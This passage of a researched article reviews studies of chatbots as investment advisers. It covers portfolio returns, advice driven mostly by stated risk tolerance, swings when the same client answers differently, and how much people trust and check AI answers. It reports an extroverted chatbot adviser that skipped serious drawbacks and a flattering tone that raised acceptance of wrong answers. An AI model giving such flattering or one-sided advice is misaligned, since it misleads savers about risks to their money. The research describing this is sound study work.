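GPT-4's portfolios and the advisory firm's performed almost equally once the researchers adjusted for exposure to the market and other common sources of return. Before that adjustment, GPT-4 seemed to win easily. For the 60-year-old with high risk tolerance, who planned to invest for only five years, GPT-4 put 63% in stocks and the firm put 39%. GPT-4's portfolio earned more largely because stocks rose between December 2016 and May 2023. The same recommendation would have looked careless if stocks had crashed in the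 fifth year.

GPT-4 also favoured American companies, a tendency known as home bias. For the 30-year-old with high risk tolerance, 78% of the stocks were American, compared with 50% in the adviser's portfolio and about 60% of the world market. The researchers warn that this could hurt investors in the long run.

Another reason to discount the results is that GPT-4's training data, which ran to September 2021, covers about three-quarters of the test period. Its recommendations may therefore have benefited from articles about which funds had recently done well. A fair test would record the advice now and check later how it performed. The researchers say the real test is still 30 years away.

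The later study of 32 models also found that their portfolios had performed about as well as professionally managed ones, and it again found signs of home bias. Larger models adapted their advice more to the investor than smaller ones did. The two studies suggest that a chatbot can put together an ordinary, low-cost portfolio, but they are poor evidence that it can beat a professional.

### How good is human advice?

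Human advisers are a fairer standard for chatbots than an ideal adviser would be. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that the Canadian advisers they studied traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little. The advisers earned net returns of −3% a year, and their clients earned roughly the same. An earlier draft (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) describes the shortfall as 2% to 3% a year after adjusting for risk, and reports that cheap index funds made up only 1.4% of the average client's portfolio.

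Most of these advisers invested their own money the same way and kept doing so after leaving the industry, so they were not cheating anyone. The identity of a client's adviser predicted the client's portfolio better than the client's age, income or risk tolerance did. The data cover three firms from 1999 to 2013, and index funds have become much more popular since, so many advisers probably do better now.

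Conflicts of interest can make financial advice worse. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained visitors with different portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers often encouraged mistakes that earned them money, and pushed expensive funds even on visitors who already had a cheap, diversified portfolio. A general-purpose chatbot earns no commission on the funds it mentions, although its developer could change that.

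In a more recent study, most of the AI models recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did (King's College London, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 2026). The extra caution could cost up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, while barely reducing long-term volatility. But advisers' fees wiped out much of their advantage.

As a rough illustration, £100,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about £265,000 in 20 years. Losing £42,000 of that is like earning 4.1% a year instead of 5%, so an adviser who prevented the loss but charged 0.9% a year would cancel out the benefit. A shortfall of 3 percentage points a year, like that of the Canadian advisers, would cost about £117,000.

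Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks than people already held. A chatbot can do this and still be more cautious than a professional, because many people own no stocks at all. Even advice that an adviser would consider too cautious can improve on what they are doing, and many of them would not have paid for an adviser anyway. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, describe human advice as costly, biased and skewed toward the wealthy.

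### What the simulation leaves out

The most encouraging results depend on people following GPT-5.2's advice exactly, every year, for almost 70 years. Real people might ignore it, follow half of it or sell everything when the market falls. Choukhmane and colleagues measured what would happen if people followed the advice, and they leave open what happens when people merely receive it. The figures for following the advice once are a better guide to what one conversation could do, but they are much smaller and still depend on people acting on the advice.

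The simulated conversations were also shorter than many real ones. GPT-5.2 could not ask a question and get an answer, which may have made its advice worse, and it had no record of earlier years. Every year, each simulated person received advice based on a different respondent's messages. A real saver who always writes cautiously would probably get cautious advice every time, so gaps between individuals could be much wider than the gaps between groups.

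The simulation also covers only part of what people need to decide. It tracks how much someone saves and what they invest in, but not whether the money goes into a pension or an ordinary account, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would help the saver choosing between an ISA and a pension. People in the simulation can't borrow either. "Debt" was one of the most common words in respondents' messages, yet the translation step counts debt payments as spending. If GPT-5.2 tells someone to pay off a credit card at 25% interest before they invest, the simulation treats that only as a reduction in saving, even though it may be very valuable advice.

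## Does the advice fit the person who asked for it?

Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would, on average, move people closer to what life cycle theory recommends. But the average can be right even when the advice is wrong for every individual, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The 30-year-old and the 60-year-old in the textbook example each have $1 million in savings and future pay combined. If both strongly dislike risk (γ = 10), the formula puts 16% of that total, or $160,000, in stocks for each of them. The 30-year-old has only $100,000 saved, so all of it should go into stocks. The 60-year-old has $800,000 saved, so 20% of it should. An adviser who noticed only that both dislike risk, and told both to hold 60% in stocks, would match the average of the theory's two recommendations but be 40 percentage points too low for the 30-year-old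 and 40 too high for the 60-year-old.

Few real advisers would put all of a cautious 30-year-old's savings in stocks. The formula assumes future pay is certain and leaves out the need for an emergency fund. More realistic assumptions would probably narrow the gap between the two savers but not close it, because the 30-year-old has decades of pay ahead to make up a loss.

If a chatbot ignores age and recommends 60% in stocks to two clients of different ages, reading the replies would not reveal the mistake. Many ordinary portfolios hold 60% in stocks, and each reply could mention the client's age and explain why 60% suits someone that old. The only way to find out whether age affected the figure is to change the age, keep everything else the same, and compare the recommendations.

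A chatbot's explanation can make its advice seem more tailored than it is. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from a German research institute, tested leading models on the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, using each country's own language. The explanations referred to local conditions, but the advice was nearly the same everywhere. The models also didn't account for the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

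### Which facts drive a recommendation

Ross and Lo call this kind of failure heuristic collapse, which means basing a decision that should weigh many facts about a client on one or two of them. To test for it, they invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance, time horizon and several other facts. Among real people, older clients tend to have more saved, which makes it hard to tell whether an adviser responded to age or to savings. Ross and Lo therefore chose the values so that the facts were almost unrelated.

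Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products, which ranged from a savings account to cryptocurrency, and explained their choices.

Ross and Lo approximated the language model's decision rule because nobody can read it directly from the model's billions of internal numbers. For each type of investment, they fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, that uses facts about the client to predict the share the language model will recommend. One kind of surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts clients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50 or whether they described themselves as aggressive investors. The more a fact improves the predictions, the more weight it gets.

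The weights add up to 1, and the researchers measured how concentrated they were:

FC = Σ s²

Here *s* is one fact's share of the weight, and Σ means adding up the squared shares of all the facts. If three facts have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, FC is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If they have equal weights, FC is 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.33. FC reaches 1 when a single fact has all the weight.

A high FC means little if the surrogate predicts the advice badly, so the researchers also checked the surrogate's accuracy. For the share that GPT-4o put in stocks, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation between clients, and FC was 0.78. Risk tolerance alone had a weight of 0.88, which contributes 0.88², or about 0.78, to FC, so the other facts added almost nothing to the score.

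| Model | Weight on risk tolerance, stocks | Weight on risk tolerance, bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |

In Ross and Lo's summary, most models gave risk tolerance 57% to 88% of the weight in their advice, although some of the detailed results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini are lower. The models recommended stocks to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Age and time horizon came next, with far less weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely than GPT-4o. In its advice on how much to keep in cash, it gave the most weight, 30%, to the client's existing accessible savings.

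Relying on one fact is sometimes correct. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o put 84% of its weight on whether the client was saving for someone's education. The product list included a 529 plan, an American account for education costs, which is of little use to a client without such costs. The result for stocks is harder to defend, because how much someone can afford to lose depends on when they need the money and what else they have.

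The weights also depend on the mix of clients. Ross and Lo spread risk tolerance evenly across four levels, from conservative to aggressive. If nearly all the clients had been moderate, risk tolerance would have explained less of the advice, and other facts about the clients would have explained more. The 88% therefore describes GPT-4o's advice to these 1,000 clients and could differ for another group.

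A saver can run a rough version of this test by asking the same question in a new chat and changing only their age or the date they need the money. A difference of a few percentage points in the recommended investment mix proves little, because replies to identical messages also vary. But if a chatbot recommends the same mix for money needed in three years as for money needed in 30, it is probably ignoring the date.

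### What web search changes

Ross and Lo repeated the test, this time instructing the model to look up current interest rates, market performance and economic conditions first. They had to make the search compulsory because the model never searched when the tool was merely available, and searched for only 0.7% of clients when encouraged to.

They scored each portfolio's diversification with the same sum of squares. Equal amounts in all 20 products would score 0.05, and everything in one product would score 1. To measure how alike two clients' portfolios were, they added up the smaller of the two holdings in each product and divided by the sum of the larger holdings, so identical portfolios score 1. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in bonds, and another has the reverse, the overlap is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60), or 0.67.

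| Model | Concentration, no search | Concentration, search | Overlap, no search | Overlap, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Searching made every model's portfolios more diversified, though only slightly for GPT-5.4. It also made different clients' portfolios more alike for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the search results pushed the models towards recommending the same current products. This is plausible because a search for today's interest rates returns much the same pages for every client.

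Search also had mixed effects on heuristic collapse. It lowered the weight on risk tolerance from 82% to 42% in GPT-4o's cash recommendations but raised it from 53.5% to 62.5% in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock recommendations.

Meanwhile, search improved GPT-5.4's explanations. Two language models from other companies compared the explanations it wrote with and without search for 100 clients. They preferred the search versions for depth 83% of the time, and for references to current market conditions every time. A client who judged the advice by its explanation would have thought search made it better, although search also made the advice more like what other clients received.

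### The same client on a different day

If one answer largely determines the advice, its reliability matters. *Same Person, Different Advice* draws on a US survey that asked the same people about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Each time, they chose one of four statements, ranging from "Not willing to take any financial risks" to being willing to take substantial risks for substantial returns. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement than they had in 2007, although the average answer barely changed.

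The researchers took 800 of these households and wrote two profiles of each. Both gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. One included the 2007 answer about risk and the other the 2009 answer. Seven current models then recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. As a control, the researchers also sent the models some of the profiles twice, unchanged.

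| Model | Average change, all households | Average change where the answer differed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

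One profile in the study describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For that person, a change of 27 percentage points means moving about $10,000 into or out of stocks because they chose an adjacent answer.

Three changes to the prompt made little difference: telling the models they had to act in the client's best interest, writing the profile in the client's own voice, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash.

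These models are newer than the ones Ross and Lo tested, but in some of them a single answer still overrode everything else. In a further test, the researchers described each of 100 households to the models eleven times, once for every answer on a scale from 0 (unwilling to take risks) to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth. Age mattered more at 10, where the models on average recommended holding 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 or over.

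That limit on older clients' stocks partly explains why the advice was least stable for the young. It moved by an average of 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people also changed their answers more often. Errors in their allocations have more years to compound.

The models had to reply with a single number and could not ask questions. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot might ask about the client's plans, or the client might object to the first suggestion. Either could make the advice more or less stable.

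### How much should one answer count?

Some change in the advice is reasonable, because the answer does contain information about the client. The researchers worked out how much it contains in four steps:

1. Treat each answer as the person's true attitude plus noise, such as a misread question or a bad mood. The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from their true attitudes. If attitudes stay the same and the noise is new each time, ρ equals the correlation between the two rounds of answers. In the US survey this was 0.47, so out of every 100 units of variation, 47 are attitude and 53 are noise.
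2. Facts such as age, income and wealth predict part of the answer. The share they predict is R², which was 0.21, or 21 units. Facts can't predict random noise, so all 21 units must be attitude.
3. The adviser already knows those facts. The answer therefore adds only the other 100 − 21 = 79 units, of which 47 − 21 = 26 are attitude.
4. The adviser should believe 26/79 of what the answer adds. In symbols, λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33.

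An adviser should therefore start from the typical answer for people of the client's age and finances, then move a third of the way towards the client's own answer. If the typical answer is level 2 and the client chooses level 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is 2.33.

By this standard, the seven models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. Calculating this requires knowing how strongly each model responds to an answer it takes at face value, because a model might already be applying a discount. The researchers tested this by adding a note that answers to the question were very reliable. Five models responded to the risk answer about as strongly without the note as with it, which suggests that they were already taking it at face value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed to discount it somewhat. Its response without the note was 77% as strong as with it, whereas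 the formula calls for 33%. The models may also have ignored the note, in which case the true excess is smaller.

The other doubtful assumption is that nobody's attitude really changed. The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the two surveys, and some people probably became more cautious. In a Swiss and German study that asked 171 people about risk twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between, the reliability was 0.57. With that figure, λ is 0.46 and the models overreact by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. Even if the reliability were 0.8, which is higher than in any repeat test of a single risk question known to the researchers, six of the models would overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, though Claude Sonnet 5.5's response would be about right.

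None of this identifies the correct portfolio for anyone. A model could pass the test by giving every client the same bad advice, because the advice would never change. The test is useful only alongside one like Ross and Lo's, which checks that the advice changes when relevant facts do.

### Warnings, extra questions and asking again

The researchers' simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt warning that answers to the risk question are not very reliable, and that about four in ten people choose a different answer a couple of years later. The warning reduced the swings by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

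The warning also changed the advice. The average share recommended for stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. The formula would have moved each client towards what their own circumstances suggested, but the models gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a standard middling portfolio.

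Three extra questions about how likely the client was to make particular investments worked no better. They made the advice steadier for most models, but they made different clients' advice more alike by about as much. They also lowered the recommended stock share by 5.8 to 12.1 points. A set of questions that all measured the same attitude might do better, though the researchers did not test that. By a standard formula, averaging three answers that each have a reliability of 0.47 gives a reliability of (3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73.

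A good human adviser would ask a client why their answers differed. In the last experiment, the models saw two answers for each of 200 households, a previous one and a new one that was a level higher or lower. The client was then asked a single question about which statement best described their attitude now and whether any difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one version the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, and in another that they had changed their mind.

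| How the model advised | Change caused by a mistaken answer | Change after a real change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| At once, with the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After one question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

These swings are larger than in the main test because every household's answer differed this time. Without the question, the models could not tell a slip from a change of mind, so the warning reduced their response to both by about half. After the question, they almost entirely ignored the slip and responded fully to the change of mind. Putting the question and the client's reply in a single prompt worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation itself.

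This was a best case, though, because the researchers wrote the question and supplied clear replies, while real clients may not know why their answer changed. A chatbot also needs a record of the earlier answer to notice the change, which a saver who starts a new chat may not provide. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied chatbots that ask people about their preferences before advising them. According to Ross and Lo, the chatbots drew out preferences as well as human advisers did, but problems followed when the chatbots got them wrong.

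### How human advisers compare

Human advisers often tailor their advice too little to the client. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) analysed the portfolios of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. Yet risk tolerance, age, income, time horizon and the other client characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in how much risk clients took. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%.

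Foerster and colleagues found that advisers made a large difference to how much risk their clients took. The difference was still large when they looked at clients who had switched advisers, to check whether similar clients were simply choosing the same adviser. Moving from an adviser a quarter of the way up the ranking for risk to one three-quarters of the way up changed the share of a client's portfolio in risky assets by 20 percentage points. The best predictor of a client's risk-taking was how much risk the adviser took with their own money.

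Client facts explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock recommendations, against 13% in these portfolios. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because real portfolios drift, real clients ignore advice, and Ross and Lo's invented clients varied more widely. Still, the contrast suggests that the model adjusted its advice to the client much more than these advisers did, though mostly in response to a single fact.

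An earlier experiment by Rumpf and colleagues found that professionals tended to respond to an investor's characteristics more than lay people did. *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026), by the same researchers, compares both groups with a language model. *Same Person, Different Advice* reports that the model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advice. The model would therefore better serve a client who has a firm and unusual preference, but a client who misreads the question about risk tolerance would be safer with a human adviser.

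Choosing a chatbot can also resemble choosing an adviser. In the study of 21 countries, the advice depended on which model a household consulted and hardly at all on where it lived. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three older models fill in a broker's questionnaire as "an individual investor". GPT-4o came out as moderately aggressive, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. People who don't mention their attitude to risk may get a portfolio that reflects the model's default. Assigning the models a different attitude to risk changed their scores far more than assigning a different age, which fits what Ross and Lo found.

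### Should the client's own answer decide?

Clients are entitled to decide how much risk to take, and a model that follows their choice could be said to respect that. Fieberg and colleagues take roughly this view. They found that the 32 models they studied adjusted portfolios to investors' stated risk preferences and concluded that the advice was generally suitable, but Ross and Lo regard the same pattern as a failure.

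There is disagreement about whether willingness to take risk is enough. The suitability standard also covers capacity, meaning how much the client can afford to lose. Suppose a 62-year-old describes himself as an aggressive investor but will need all his savings in two years to pay off a mortgage. Putting most of the money in stocks would match his answer, but he could lose the house after a bad year. An adviser could point this out and recommend something safer without disrespecting him.

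The answer may not reflect a settled preference either. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A chatbot that follows the latest answer would tell these investors to hold more in stocks after prices rise and less after prices fall.

Discounting a client's answer pulls the advice towards the typical choice of similar people. With λ at 0.33, an adviser treats two-thirds of the difference between a client and that group as noise. This works well on average but is wrong for someone who has thought carefully and really is unusual. It would also be hard to justify if the prediction used gender, which affected GPT-5.2's advice even when nothing else about the person changed. The warning raised the share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they wanted no risk, and nobody asked them whether they meant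 it.

Overriding a client who wants too much risk is easier to justify than overriding one who wants too little. A loss the client can't afford may do lasting damage, whereas people can reasonably accept lower returns for peace of mind, as long as they know what they are giving up. A 30-year-old who refuses all risk may not realise that $10,000 grows to about $55,000 in 35 years at 5% a year, but only to $20,000 at 2%. She should also hear that stocks can lose half their value in that time and may not earn 5%. If she still wants no stocks after hearing this, an adviser has good reason to recommend none. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash would also recommend 0% in stocks, but after seeing a single answer and without finding out whether she understood the choice.

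## How far do people trust and act on the answers?

A recommendation, good or bad, affects only people who act on it. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an answer beyond what the system's accuracy justifies, and underreliance when they reject help that was right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Someone can trust a chatbot and still check its answer, or doubt it and follow it anyway to save time.

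### What people say they do

In April 2026, the consultancy Yonder ran an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with everyday bank accounts for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Of these adults, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting, reviewing investments or completing a tax return. Among those users, 72% had it explain or summarise information and 61% had it suggest what they should do, so at least a third did both. About a quarter of users uploaded personal documents such as bank statements.

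Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice depend heavily on the question asked. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites one American survey in which 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information, and another in which 18% of adults who had recently sought financial guidance had used it.

The FCA also asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next. They could choose more than one answer.

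| Product | Compared the answer with other information | Followed the suggestion | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 62% | 25% | 3% |
| Current accounts | 72% | 22% | 2% |
| Savings accounts | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| Investments | 78% | 18% | 6% |
| Home insurance | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Vehicle insurance | 75% | 14% | 3% |

Hardly any of these users ignored the chatbot's answer. Most say they compared it with something else, which sounds careful, but the survey doesn't show what they chose afterwards. Someone who read one comparison site and then bought the product the chatbot named could have reported only the comparison.

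Only 40% of all consumers knew that they would have no formal route to put things right if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. People who used AI for personal finance were about as likely to know this (39%), but they were much less likely to say they didn't know, and 41% of them picked at least one route that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of all consumers. Using a chatbot may give people a false sense of protection, or people who already feel protected may be more willing to use one.

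A second FCA survey, in July 2026, covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, more than trusted television and radio (47%) or the press (46%). Nearly a third wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 44% thought that regulation covered AI-generated financial information. Most (73%) knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. But 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI produced, so at least 24% must have thought this while also understanding that they should check the sources.

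Surveys can't reliably measure how much people check the answers. Respondents may remember themselves as more careful than they were, and those who say they "compared" an answer may have spent an hour reading the official guidance or only glanced at a second search result. Surveys also can't show whether the people who followed a suggestion were wrong to do so.

### What people do when researchers can watch

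Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual multiple-choice questions, mostly not about money. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search.

Participants split into two groups, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visiting one. Whether someone visited a website depended far more on the person than on the question, and people were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. An average such as the FCA's 75% could likewise combine people who nearly always check with people who almost never do.

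The experiment probably overstates how often people check answers in everyday use. The search button invited participants to check, they knew that a browser extension was recording their visits, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

Records of ordinary conversations show less checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges on all kinds of subjects from two public collections. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, they asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Some users who did neither may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which a chat record can't capture.

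### Liking a chatbot and being helped by it

In the FCA's second pilot, Ahmed and colleagues had people choose a savings account on a simulated website. One group had a page of questions and answers, another had that page and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot-only group picked the right account less often than either of the others.

People with the chatbot did worse than people with the page partly because many barely used it and so saw less information. But even those who used it a lot did worse. They had to pick questions from a fixed list instead of typing their own, so the chatbot was more like a clumsy menu than like ChatGPT. The more general lesson is that people who had seen the chatbot said afterwards that they were keener to use one for future financial decisions, although as a group they had chosen worse.

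Takayanagi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a chatbot that could hold a real conversation. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The chatbot interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed four companies with them one at a time. The participant then ranked the four shares, and the researchers scored how closely that ranking matched an expert's. A score of 1 means the two rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated and −1 means one reversed the other. Rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring shares score 0.8.

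The generic adviser discussed the shares without using anything from the interview. The other three advisers received a summary of the interview, and two of them also had an assigned personality. The table separates interviews in which the chatbot captured more than half of the investor's preferences from the rest.

| Adviser | All participants | Preferences captured | Preferences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
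| Generic | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

An adviser that had misunderstood the client was worse than one that knew nothing about them. The chatbots often misunderstood one of the three invented investors, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. They captured 53% of that investor's preferences, against 89% for a human expert, but came close to the expert on the other two investors.

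Participants couldn't tell the generic adviser from the personalised one. They rated the generic adviser 5.76 out of 7 for understanding their needs and the personalised one 5.72. They also rated the two equally for knowledge of the shares. They had just spent about five minutes answering the generic adviser's questions, which may be why they felt understood.

Participants preferred the extroverted adviser to the conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. They were more willing to use it again (5.46 versus 4.89), and those whose preferences both advisers had captured also felt more content to rely on it (5.24 versus 4.71). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account and seemed less confident to some people.

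Only 31 people compared the two personalities, so the gap in ranking quality could be partly due to chance. None of them had their own money at stake, and the model was a small one from 2024. The finding that participants couldn't recognise personalised advice is more reliable. A better model would not necessarily fix that problem, because it arises when clients don't know enough to judge the advice.

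### What makes an answer convincing

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake a chatbot's fluent prose for reliability, and that structured replies, assertive phrasing and citations strengthen this impression by making the chatbot sound like an expert.

Kapadia and colleagues measured how much wording alone matters. They had ChatGPT answer eight financial dilemmas, including ones about credit card debt and emergency savings, in a neutral style. They then rewrote each answer twice, once in the style of a professional financial planner and once in the style of an online forum member, keeping the figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. 285 American adults rated the answers.

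Participants rated the professional version 0.33 standard deviations higher than the AI version for being readable, well reasoned and relevant. This is a modest effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average professional version would score higher than about 63% of the AI versions. Participants were also less concerned that the professional version was harmful or misleading, by 0.25 standard deviations. They then ranked all three versions of an answer to a new dilemma side by side. Among those who saw no labels, 48% ranked the professional version first and 21% ranked the AI version first.

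Labels had a smaller effect. Marking an answer as an expert's raised the source's perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations, whoever had written it, while marking it as AI made no clear difference. The preference for the professional style is partly reasonable, because that style explained trade-offs and long-term consequences, but any chatbot can write that way on request. The study also measured what advice people said they would be comfortable following, and nobody had to act on it.

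In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional language. The other half saw the same facts in a neutral tone. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer in the neutral tone would have about a 67% chance of accepting it in the warm tone. Only seven participants mentioned tone when they explained how they had decided whom to believe. However, warmth didn't clearly reduce the number of questions people got right, so the result needs repeating.

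A citation can make an answer seem authoritative even when readers can't trace the source. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The gap is probably smaller now, because the records go back to 2023, when few chatbots searched the web. Some records may also have lost their links when users exported them. A saver who reads "according to HMRC guidance" still can't look up the source unless the reply specifies which guidance.

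### When a chatbot asks questions first

Chatbots increasingly ask about users before recommending anything, as a good adviser does. Asking gives them better information to base their advice on, but it also seems to make people less critical of that advice.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as renting a flat within a budget or buying a car. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement that was still on the screen, such as a limit on the rent.

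| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People became more likely to accept both good and bad answers. They were also worse at catching mistakes on the topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of the flawed answers when the mistake concerned one of those topics and 43% when it concerned something else. A saver who has just told a chatbot about their attitude to risk may therefore check the advice about risk least closely.

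Questions can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are flawed when the chatbot asks nothing, and people accept 39% of the flawed ones, or about eight. If asking questions raises that rate to 52%, it must also cut the number of flawed answers to 15, a quarter fewer, for people to accept no more of them than before. Asking could easily prevent more errors than that when the advice depends on facts only the client knows. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers fixed the number of flawed answers in advance.

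### What makes people more careful

It helps to some extent when a chatbot admits doubt. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, but they don't give the size of the effect. In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that after a hedged answer, users were slightly more inclined to ask for support than to argue. This correlation doesn't show that hedging caused the difference, because chatbots may hedge most on subjects people would question anyway.

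Hedging is useful only if a chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that current models can't do this reliably. If a chatbot expresses as much doubt about the £20,000 ISA allowance as about an invented savings account, people will be less willing to rely on either answer.

Zheng and colleagues also cite research finding that sources can help people reject wrong answers, but people have to open them. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, participants opened a source for 46% of the answers when the assistant had asked no questions and 37% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one answer that contradicted its own source and one that broke a stated requirement. Six spotted the broken requirement, which they could find by rereading the task, but only one spotted the contradiction, which required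 opening the source.

Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were even less interested in the chatbot's links, which made up 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. They preferred to run their own searches, which were independent of the chatbot but didn't make them more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree, and many participants stopped at the first page that matched an answer. Someone checking the £12,000 cash ISA limit could also stop at the first match, because many pages from before the government cancelled it still give it as the limit.

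When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about AI and chatbots were more likely to find the right answer, with odds about 50% higher for each standard deviation of knowledge. They didn't check more often, so they were probably better at judging what they found. People who tended to consult a second AI tool also did better, with odds about a third higher per standard deviation. But the same person did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the benefit may come from traits of the people who do this rather than from the second opinion.

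The case for general disclaimers is weak. Most of the young investors in the FCA survey already knew that AI makes mistakes and that they should check its sources, which is about all a standard disclaimer covers. More than a third were still content to rely on AI alone. A more useful warning would at least specify the figure to check and the page to check it on.

### Why advice is harder to check than a rule

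A saver can confirm the ISA allowance on one official page, as long as the page is current. They can also catch most errors in a capital gains tax bill by using an independent calculator, provided they enter the right facts.

A saver can't look up whether they personally should choose an ISA or a pension. A search will find other people's opinions, written for readers with different incomes and plans. If those opinions match the chatbot's answer, that may only be because it learned from similar articles. Asking another chatbot has the same weakness. The seven chatbots that all recommended the 4% rule for retirement don't provide independent evidence for it if they all learned it from the same kind of article.

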